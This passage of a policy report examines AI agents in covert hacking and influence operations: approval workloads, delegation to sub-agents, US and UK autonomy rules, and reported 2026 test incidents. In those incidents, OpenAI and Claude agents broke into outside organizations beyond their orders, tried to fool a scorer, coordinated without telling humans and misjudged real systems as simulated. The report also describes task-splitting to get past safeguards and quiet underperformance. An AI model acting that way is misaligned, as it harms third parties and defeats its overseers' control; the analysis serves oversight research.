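| 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 | 5,000 hours | 9 seconds |

An officer who has 90 seconds per request can read it but hardly check it, and with 9 seconds, approval is a formality. Reviewing a million actions properly would take about 31 full-time officers, which would cancel much of the saving from using an agent. A million actions is plausible, because a system that took one action per second would pass 2.5 million in 30 days. The 2025 campaign run with Claude exceeded one action per second at its peak.

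A service that falls behind on reviews can hire more reviewers, slow the agent down or send fewer decisions to people. The last option requires the fewest resources. If officials raise the threshold so that only 0.2 percent of a million actions count as needing judgment, the 20,000 decisions fall to 2,000. Nobody has to announce that humans now approve less, because the rule that "a human reviews every sensitive step" still applies, even though fewer steps count as sensitive.

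The arithmetic also holds only if someone can pick out the right 200 actions. Just skimming all 10,000 at 30 seconds each would take an officer 83 hours, so the agent or another program will probably do the picking. If it misses one in ten, 20 decisions that needed a person will never reach one, and the officer can't tell from the queue that they are missing.

Waiting for approval also slows the agent. If it waited an average of three hours for each answer, 200 decisions would hold it up for 600 of the month's 720 hours. Its operators would be tempted to let it continue before the officer answered, and the officer would then be approving something that had already happened. In the 2025 campaign, Claude had already downloaded results from a database before a person approved what to take.

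### Agents that direct agents and describe their own work

When a lead agent divides its work among sub-agents, the officer who approved its plan may never see the instructions it gives them. Suppose the officer tells the lead agent to stay away from medical systems. The lead agent gives one sub-agent a list of network addresses to test and leaves out the restriction, because nothing on the list looks medical. The sub-agent then finds appointment records on one of the machines and has no reason to stop, because it never received the officer's restriction.

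The same loss happens in human organizations, where orders get shorter as they pass down. But a junior officer usually knows what kind of operation is under way and can guess which limits apply, while a sub-agent may know only its own task. The operators of the 2025 campaign exploited this by splitting their intrusions into tasks that each looked legitimate to Claude. A state that divides its work this way for efficiency could accidentally disable its own agents' safeguards.

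Lead agents can also approve sub-agents' requests. If a sub-agent asks whether it may enter a supplier's network and the lead agent agrees, the log will show a request and an approval, just as it would if an officer had agreed. An inspector would have to check whether an officer or an agent gave each approval.

When a request does reach a human reviewer, they will normally read a summary because the raw record of several hours' work takes too long to read. If the agent wrote the summary, the reviewer is relying on the agent both to propose the action and to describe its risks. An agent that failed to notice that a server belonged to a hospital will not mention the hospital in its request, so even a careful reviewer could approve an operation that should have been stopped.

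Presidents also decide from summaries, and human staff can leave out awkward facts. But a president can question the staff, ask another department for its view and fire anyone who misled him. An officer can question an agent too, but its answer may rely on the same mistaken picture of the network as its summary. A second agent with independent access to the evidence would help more, particularly if it ran on a different model and was told to look for reasons to refuse approval.

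### The case for delegating

Approving fewer steps can improve human judgment. If an officer in the illustrative operation had to approve all 10,000 actions at one minute each, the officer would need 167 hours, more than a full working month, and would spend only a minute on each of the 200 difficult decisions. If the agent handles the routine steps, the officer can spend 15 minutes on each difficult one.

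Speed is another reason. The attack on Taiwan in July lasted only days, so if a government needed weeks to approve a response against the attackers' servers, the attackers would probably have moved by then. The administration argued for NSPM-13 on the grounds that delay does harm even when no official has to answer for it.

But a faster agent helps little if the surrounding process stays slow. At the IST panel, Nick Leiserson argued that the August program could offer speed or deconfliction, but not both. Deconfliction means checking that one operation will not ruin another, for example by attacking servers that prosecutors are quietly watching before an indictment. These checks use up the time that private companies were supposed to save. This problem also pushes governments toward mandates, since an agent can work at full speed only if officials have settled any conflicts before it starts.

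Skilled operators are also scarce, and agents would let a small team do more. This argument for using them is strongest for laborious work with little risk, such as mapping a criminal group's servers from public information. It is weaker for the decision to attack the servers, which takes a person a few minutes and seldom delays an operation.

Delegation can also make officials state their limits more clearly. A commander can tell an experienced team to "be sensible" about civilian systems, but for an agent someone has to write down which networks it may enter and which effects it may cause. Separate software can then enforce part of that list by blocking connections to unlisted addresses. CSIS suggests a list of permitted targets for the private companies, and such a list would suit agents even better. It works well for limits that officials can express as addresses or methods, but an instruction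 to avoid embarrassing the president is harder to enforce.

Agents can also leave fuller records than people do. Nobody seems to have written down what the Kennedys knew about the plots to kill Castro, but a well-designed system could log every command, every approval and the exact wording of its mandate. Investigators could later find out who had authorized what. This works only if the government keeps the logs and gives someone time to read them, and a service that values deniability may not want to do either.

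US Army Cyber Command discusses delegation in terms of "risk acceptance." In the military, a commander accepts a risk by deciding that an operation is worth the risk and answering for the result. An agent cannot answer for the result, because nobody can demote it or put it on trial. When an agent "accepts" a risk, a commander has already accepted it, along with every similar risk the agent will run.

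Small risks add up under a broad mandate. Suppose each of 10,000 actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 63 percent, even though each action alone looks safe enough to leave to an agent. To accept that risk knowingly, a commander needs a decent estimate of how often the agent makes serious mistakes on a foreign network, and tests on the Army's own systems may not provide one.

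## What do existing rules on autonomy cover, and what do they leave out?

The most detailed US rules on machine autonomy apply to weapons. They explicitly exclude cyberspace capabilities, and they don't cover influence campaigns, which use no force. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 covers AI agents in both cyber operations and influence campaigns, but its public text sets few specific limits on them. It also replaced a framework that had extra safeguards specifically for self-spreading AI malware. AI companies also set limits in their contracts, and the US government has spent much of 2026 trying to remove them.

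### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general category, such as any tank of a certain model. In this report's terms for AI agents, a semi-autonomous weapon works from an approved plan, while an autonomous one operates under something closer to a mandate.

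Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

Even officials have misstated what the directive requires. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that a human had to authorize every engagement, and calls him "simply wrong". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official similarly claimed in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

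Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before the military fields them. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

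### Why hacking and influence agents fall outside it

The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" without a stated reason. The first version, from November 2012, had a similar exclusion. At that time, officials outside the military would have reviewed many cyber operations anyway. NSPM-13 loosened that review in 2018, but the Pentagon kept the exclusion when it rewrote the directive in 2023.

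Military hacking agents, such as those the Army wants under ECHOTRIBBLE, are still subject to other rules. The president or the secretary of defense has to authorize a clandestine operation, lawyers review cyber capabilities intended as weapons, and the law of war applies in armed conflict. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But none of these rules requires a senior review of how much an agent decides for itself.

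The table takes some of the directive's requirements for autonomous weapons and shows what reviewers might ask if similar ones applied to hacking agents.

| Requirement for an autonomous weapon | Equivalent question about a hacking agent |
|---|---|
| It finishes within a set time and area, or else stops or asks an operator | Which networks may it enter, and when must it stop? |
| Its design accounts for risks to non-targets | How does it find out what else runs on a server before disabling it? |
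| Testers try it against adversaries who adapt, and look for unexpected behavior | What does it do when defenders plant false files for it to find? |
| Operators have clear procedures for switching it off | Can anyone stop it inside a network that blocks outgoing connections? |
| Substantial changes to its algorithms, mission or targets require a new review | Does replacing the underlying AI model count as a substantial change? |

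Deleting the exclusion would not be enough to bring hacking agents before the senior reviewers. If officers named each server, the agent would count as a semi-autonomous system, and those need no senior approval. If the agent chose the servers itself but only disabled them, the Pentagon could argue that it was applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which is also exempt from that approval. That argument would be weaker if the servers ran a hospital. The directive's general standards on testing and human judgment would apply in either case, but the ones that assume a physical battlefield would need rewriting. For example, a geographic limit is hard to apply to an agent that passes through machines in three countries to reach a target in a fourth.

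Influence agents fall outside the directive for a different reason. It covers the application of force and excludes systems that are not weapons. An agent that runs a hundred fake personas applies no force, so the directive does not require an officer to judge what it writes or to whom. The directive also binds only the Pentagon and its components, so an AI agent run by the CIA would fall outside it whatever the agent did.

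### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It applies to the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It therefore reaches a CIA influence agent as well as an Army hacking agent or an armed drone. Its policy has four pillars:

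- Adoption. Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers to AI and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- Adaptation. They should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize it or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- Assurance. The AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must test it, and make sure that no company can disable it or materially change it without the government's approval.
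- Accountability. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, "embed ideological bias" or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance.

Two of the memorandum's definitions matter most for delegation. The first is "chain of command", a designated "succession of individuals through which authority, direction, and control is exercised" to achieve a lawful objective. Because the chain is made up of individuals, an AI agent cannot be part of it, and a lead agent's approval of a sub-agent's request does not come from anyone in the chain. But the definition does not specify how much each person must know or decide, so an official who gives an agent a one-line mandate and reads about the results a month later still belongs to a chain of command.

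The second is "controllability", which means that people can monitor a system's actions and their results, and can correct it when necessary. An agent can meet this definition without anyone approving its actions beforehand. The definition also sets no time limit for monitoring or correction. If an agent wipes a server overnight and its operators read the log in the morning, they have monitored the outcome, but the only correction left may be to stop the agent from doing it again.

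The memorandum contains no specific rule on deceiving foreign audiences. Its ban on embedding ideological bias, read literally, might cover an agent that writes propaganda, but the administration generally uses that phrase to mean political slant in the AI models agencies buy.

Most of the detail was to come later. The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and other officials had the same deadline to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. A classified annex was also due by then, and standard methods for testing AI were due a month later.

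By early December 2026, no updated version of the directive was public. It is unclear whether officials have issued the governance policy, and the public will not see the annex. The new directive may also have to define basic terms, since *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) noted in July that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

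The Pentagon has meanwhile moved to create a new organization for such weapons. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the Biden framework had listed

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". The main guidance was a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

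- profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
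- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers;
- remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt if they followed minimum practices such as assessing the risks, testing the system and training the people who oversaw it. The uses on this list included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a terrorist or other security threat, and producing finished intelligence with AI alone.

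The list also included malicious software that would spread by itself, damage critical infrastructure, or let AI write or rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risked unintended results. An agent that moved through a foreign network on its own and adapted its code would probably have qualified. The framework did not ban such an agent, but this entry was the clearest example in the public US rules of safeguards designed for autonomous hacking software. Neither list mentioned deceiving people abroad.

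### Responsible acceleration or fewer safeguards?

The administration presents NSPM-11 as a way to move faster without giving up control. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says it gives the military and intelligence agencies the best AI while ensuring responsible use.

Some independent experts largely agree with this account of the text. Nguyen and Horowitz wrote separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested advanced models, and companies took part voluntarily. NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of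 their contracts.

Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for autonomous weapons policy, sees more continuity than change in the two presidents' memorandums. Both are consistent with what experts from both parties have long argued, that humans must remain accountable for military AI. He has doubts about implementation, because an accountability framework works only if the people enforcing it respect other institutions' checks, and he questions whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

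In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that NSPM-11 invokes constitutional rights but tells agencies little about how to protect them, whereas the Biden framework had listed concrete steps. EPIC also criticizes the memorandum for referring to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

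In a letter to Hegseth a week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze changes to Directive 3000.09. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident. Host countries could then restrict US bases or flights. None of his six numbered questions is about cyber or influence operations, although an adversary could also manipulate a hacking agent to cause an incident.

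The more accurate reading depends on the type of operation. Horowitz's case for continuity is fairly strong for physical weapons, because the 2023 directive is still the public rule and the memorandum orders an update without repealing it. EPIC's reading fits better for a hacking agent, because the directive never covered one and the framework that did is gone, with no specific public replacement. The classified annex might contain a replacement, but outsiders cannot check. For influence operations abroad, neither president's public rules set specific limits on what AI could do, so there was little to remove.

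### Suppliers' terms as a second set of rules

The US government buys most of its advanced AI from companies, whose contracts can prohibit uses that the law allows. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work as of January. They permitted offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

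In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it.

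The talks broke down on February 27, 2026. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Congress created that designation to keep adversaries from using suppliers to sabotage or spy on military systems.

Hegseth used two laws, and the courts have so far split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also blocked the government-wide ban. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

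The other designation rests on a 2018 supply chain law (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during an operation.

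Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider its case, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). In late November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

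The dispute has had little direct effect on the rules for covert operations, because both sides already accepted hacking. Neither limit Anthropic defended would have stopped an agent from disabling a foreign ministry's servers or running a propaganda campaign abroad.

Anthropic also had no practical way to enforce its terms. The court found that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic could ban the Chinese group in 2025 only because that group was using the company's own service. If an American unit had broken the contract, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from someone else.

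NSPM-11 turns the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their missions depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

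The government has a reasonable argument for this. If a company could switch off an agent in the middle of a secret operation, it might leave the job half finished and the intrusion exposed. Companies also lack the information and the democratic authority to decide which operations a country should run.

However, a supplier was one of the few parties outside the government that could refuse to take part. "All lawful uses" is also a loose limit for covert action, because a finding can lawfully approve a breach of another state's sovereignty. Nguyen argues that the dispute did not settle who should set the limits, and wants Congress to set them.

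### British policy and the UN talks

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is broader than the Pentagon's directive. Its ethical principles cover military AI in general, including software that is not part of a weapon, so in principle they apply to a military agent that hacks or spreads propaganda. But its more specific requirement, for "context-appropriate human involvement", concerns weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

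The policy also does not govern MI6 or GCHQ, which answer to the foreign secretary. It is somewhat unclear whether it covers the National Cyber Force, which runs offensive cyber operations for Britain and draws staff from both the military and the intelligence agencies. If the military and the agencies built an agent together, officials would have to decide whose rules applied to it.

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under a UN treaty restricting certain conventional weapons to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The guiding principles they agreed on in 2019 mention hacking only as a danger to such weapons that their makers should build safeguards against. The principles do not treat a hacking agent as a weapon itself, and the talks do not cover influence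 operations.

Separate UN talks do cover hacking by states. In 2015, governments agreed on voluntary norms, including one against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure through cyber operations. This norm applies whether a person or an AI agent does the damage, but it does not require a human to make the decision. A government that wanted an international rule on autonomous hacking would therefore have to persuade either the weapons negotiators to address hacking or the cyber negotiators to address autonomy.

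## Do AI agents keep to their orders, and would they refuse unlawful ones?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' systems without being asked to, during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Some noted in their reasoning that a target was off limits and attacked it anyway. Others treated a real company as part of the exercise. Few stopped on their own, and in the largest case no agent alerted a human. So a state cannot yet count on an agent with a broad mandate to stay within that mandate, or to object if the mandate is unlawful.

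### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from July 7 to 13. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

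The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking in, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

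METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. An agent could have several motives.

Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their orders. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same problem but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen access to explore them. Such concerns rarely changed what an agent did. Among agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in.

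No agent told a human about its concerns. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the shared message board and accepted the other agents' answer as authoritative.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had received a warning on July 4, when heavy activity by earlier agents caused an outage on an internal system. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests, wiped the messages those agents had left, and approved a restart on July 7. By the next day, new agents were exchanging messages again. The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later.

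METR's staff had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. The records were so long that the staff relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. The figures for how many agents took part are therefore more reliable than those for why they did.

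### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The instructions did not list the systems it was allowed to touch.

| Model | What it did | What it misjudged |
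|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Called the internet a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' systems after its own target shut down | Took them for other competitors' targets |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted an account | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it had permission |
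| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from Claude's own account of its beliefs. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1 percent of it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue.

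Reminders about scope helped only briefly. The researchers replayed the incident from points just before harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, but 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

Opus 4.7 responded more to evidence about whether it had permission. It had attacked a company because it shared a name with the model's fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. In replays, the model interacted with the company's site about 69 percent of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

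Two of the models might have done no harm if they had been able to give up. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the abort command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times. The internal research model had no abort command. When researchers replayed its incident and told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

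The internal model also stopped on its own in the original incident, after recognizing a real company's name. That may have been luck, because when researchers replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time.

Newer models do better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is assessing its own products, but METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

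Better isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but a hacking agent in a real operation needs a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions in that test too.

### From tests to secret operations

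These agents were taking tests, not carrying out a government's orders. Incidents were more likely because the companies had switched off some of the safeguards that normally limit hacking, and because many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Even so, the incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, although most had nothing to do with hacking. These figures can't be used to estimate an error rate for secret operations.

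But an intelligence service would probably switch off the same safeguards, because they would block its work. Its agents would also face impossible tasks, such as copying a document that the target had never put online. And they would have to judge which targets their orders covered, which the tested agents got wrong. If officers told an agent to find out a rival's negotiating position and the foreign ministry's network proved too well defended, the agent would have to decide whether the ministry's law firm, its software supplier or a diplomat's family was a permitted target. In a simpler case, Opus 4.7 inferred permission from a shared name.

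Clearer orders would have helped keep Opus 4.7 within its limits, since it stopped when told that a target was forbidden. They would have helped less with the OpenAI agents, which looked for ways around limits that were already clear. Mythos 5 would have needed an officer to keep repeating the limits, which is hard in an operation designed to run for weeks with little contact.

Judging what is real is harder in espionage than in a test, because defenders plant fake servers and documents to attract intruders and study them. A good spying agent should therefore suspect that some of what it finds is fake. But the same suspicion could lead it to treat a real hospital as fake, much as Mythos 5 did with real companies, and consider it acceptable to damage.

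Services also want agents that don't give up easily. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, the gap between what an agent pursues and what its operators want. A service that chose agents for their persistence might be selecting for the trait that led the agents in the tests to exceed their limits.

### How operators lose control

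An operator loses control when an agent acts outside the operator's intent and the operator cannot promptly see or stop it. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, and Anthropic lost control of the early Opus 4.6, which broke into an outsider's systems in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. Researchers who study highly autonomous cyber-capable agents worry about a worse outcome, in which operators permanently lose the ability to direct an agent or shut it down. Nobody has publicly reported this in a real operation, but the researchers describe three ways it could happen.

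One risk is misaligned goals. An agent might pursue something measurable, like a score, instead of what its operator wanted, or it might resist being switched off. An agent built to disrupt a military network could spread into civilian systems and shut down hospitals. The 2026 tests provide clear evidence that agents pursue the wrong goal. The OpenAI agents put a passing score ahead of their instructions, and Claude models kept searching inside real companies for a flag, the secret they had to retrieve. There was little sign of agents resisting shutdown. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and some OpenAI agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which does not look like an attempt to survive.

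An adversary might also capture an agent by feeding it false information, planting hidden instructions in what it reads, or taking over the channel through which it receives orders. Researchers have made AI models misbehave in experiments by such means. The Chinese group that deceived Claude in 2025 did something related when it got a company's model to break the company's own rules. No public case shows one state taking over another's covert agent, but METR's findings suggest it might be easy. Agents on the message board took assignments from strangers, and at first they had no way to check who had sent a message. Some began to sign their messages only after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action on a system. At least one agent accepted a signature without checking it.

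The third is failure among several agents, whose combined behavior can cause harm even when each one works as designed. The outage on July 4 was a small example, caused by the volume of the agents' activity. The attack on Hugging Face was a larger example that also involved misalignment. About 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part until one found a way to read the company's files, after which more than 90 percent did. The agents also developed rules for vetoing each other's plans, but these did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none answered.

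A state could have trouble noticing any of these failures in time. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it followed the model's reasoning and also treated everything as simulated.

### Refusal as a check on unlawful orders

Besides doing more than its orders allow, an agent could follow orders it ought to refuse. Secret operations have few outside critics, so the people who carry them out are sometimes the only ones who can object.

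Human officials have sometimes curbed secret programs by reporting them or refusing to approve them. In 1973, the CIA's director asked employees to report any activities that might fall outside the agency's charter. Their answers filled almost 700 pages and contributed to the revelations that led to the Church investigation. In March 2004, the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify part of a secret surveillance program, and he and other senior officials prepared to resign. President George W. Bush then changed the program.

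Objections work partly because people are hard to replace. If an experienced team refuses an operation, its superiors have to find another team, explain the first one's departure and risk a leak. US law also lets intelligence employees and contractors take urgent complaints to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general.

Anyone trying to seize power has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that obedient AI could remove this check. A leader with AI systems that did the same work and obeyed only the leader would need far fewer people.

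Their subject is the seizure of power at home, which needs many more people than a secret operation abroad. A covert team is small, and its members have agreed to do things that would be crimes in other jobs. Such teams do not always object, as the plots to kill Castro and the Iran-Contra sales showed. But the argument has some force for operations that people have balked at, such as spying on citizens or deceiving voters at home. A president who wanted an agency to do that would now have to persuade a number of officers, but with AI agents might need only a few loyal officials and a technician.

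Today's models sometimes refuse. ChatGPT would not help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, and one agent stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face, though it did nothing to stop the 700 that joined. But an agent's refusal differs from an officer's because the operator can start a new copy, describe the task differently or switch to another model without anyone outside knowing.

Copies of one model also tend to behave alike. If the model is trained to accept an order, a hundred copies would probably all accept it, whereas a few in a group of a hundred officers may object. Whoever trains the model, or chooses which model to buy, then makes a decision that each officer used to make individually.

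### The objection to tools that refuse

Military officials reasonably object that a tool that may refuse orders is unreliable. An agent that stopped halfway through an operation could do as much damage as a supplier that switched it off, a worry that helped the Pentagon win one of its court cases against Anthropic. An agent that refuses a lawful order because of its maker's values also lets the company overrule the government, which is the democratic objection to suppliers' limits. An adversary could also trigger refusals deliberately, for example by labeling a military server as a hospital's.

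These objections are strongest against refusals that nobody can predict. The armed forces already rely on people who must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and commanders plan around that because they know roughly which orders those are. An agent that always refused the same short list of acts, and did so before an operation began, would be easier to work with than one that hesitated midway. Commanders also have as much reason to worry that an unreliable agent will do too much as that it will do too little.

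An agent with ethical doubts about a task might also do it badly without saying so. In a secret operation, this would probably be worse than either obedience or open refusal. The commander would think, for example, that the agent had searched a network thoroughly and found nothing. Nobody would learn that the order had raised a concern, so the agent's reluctance would not act as a check. It would also be hard to tell whether a search had failed because the agent was unwilling, the model was weak or the document was never there.

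### Law-following AI

One proposal would make refusals more predictable by basing them on law instead of a company's values. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and argues that they should be designed to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, explains that agents would put compliance with the law above their other objectives. They would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

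O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before governments entrust AI agents with power, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. An officer could then no longer get around a legal limit by finding a more compliant copy of the agent.

It is less clear which laws a spying agent would follow. An early forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following agent as one that complies with "some defined set of human-originating rules" as if they applied to it as they would to a human. In reply to a critic, the post's author added that the agent need not follow all laws. Somebody therefore has to choose the set, and that choice would largely determine which espionage orders the agent refuses.

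Nearly every state makes it a crime to steal its secrets, so an AI agent that obeyed the target country's law could hardly spy at all. Human case officers routinely break such laws with their own government's approval. If an agent worked for the United States and had to obey only US law, it could do a great deal, since that law leaves room for authorized hacking and for breaches of another state's sovereignty. It would still have to refuse some orders, such as an order to run a covert action aimed at American politics. But obeying US law would do little to protect the people it targeted abroad.

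How well the sponsor's law guards against abuse also depends on the sponsor. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese agent designed to follow that law would be more obedient to the state.

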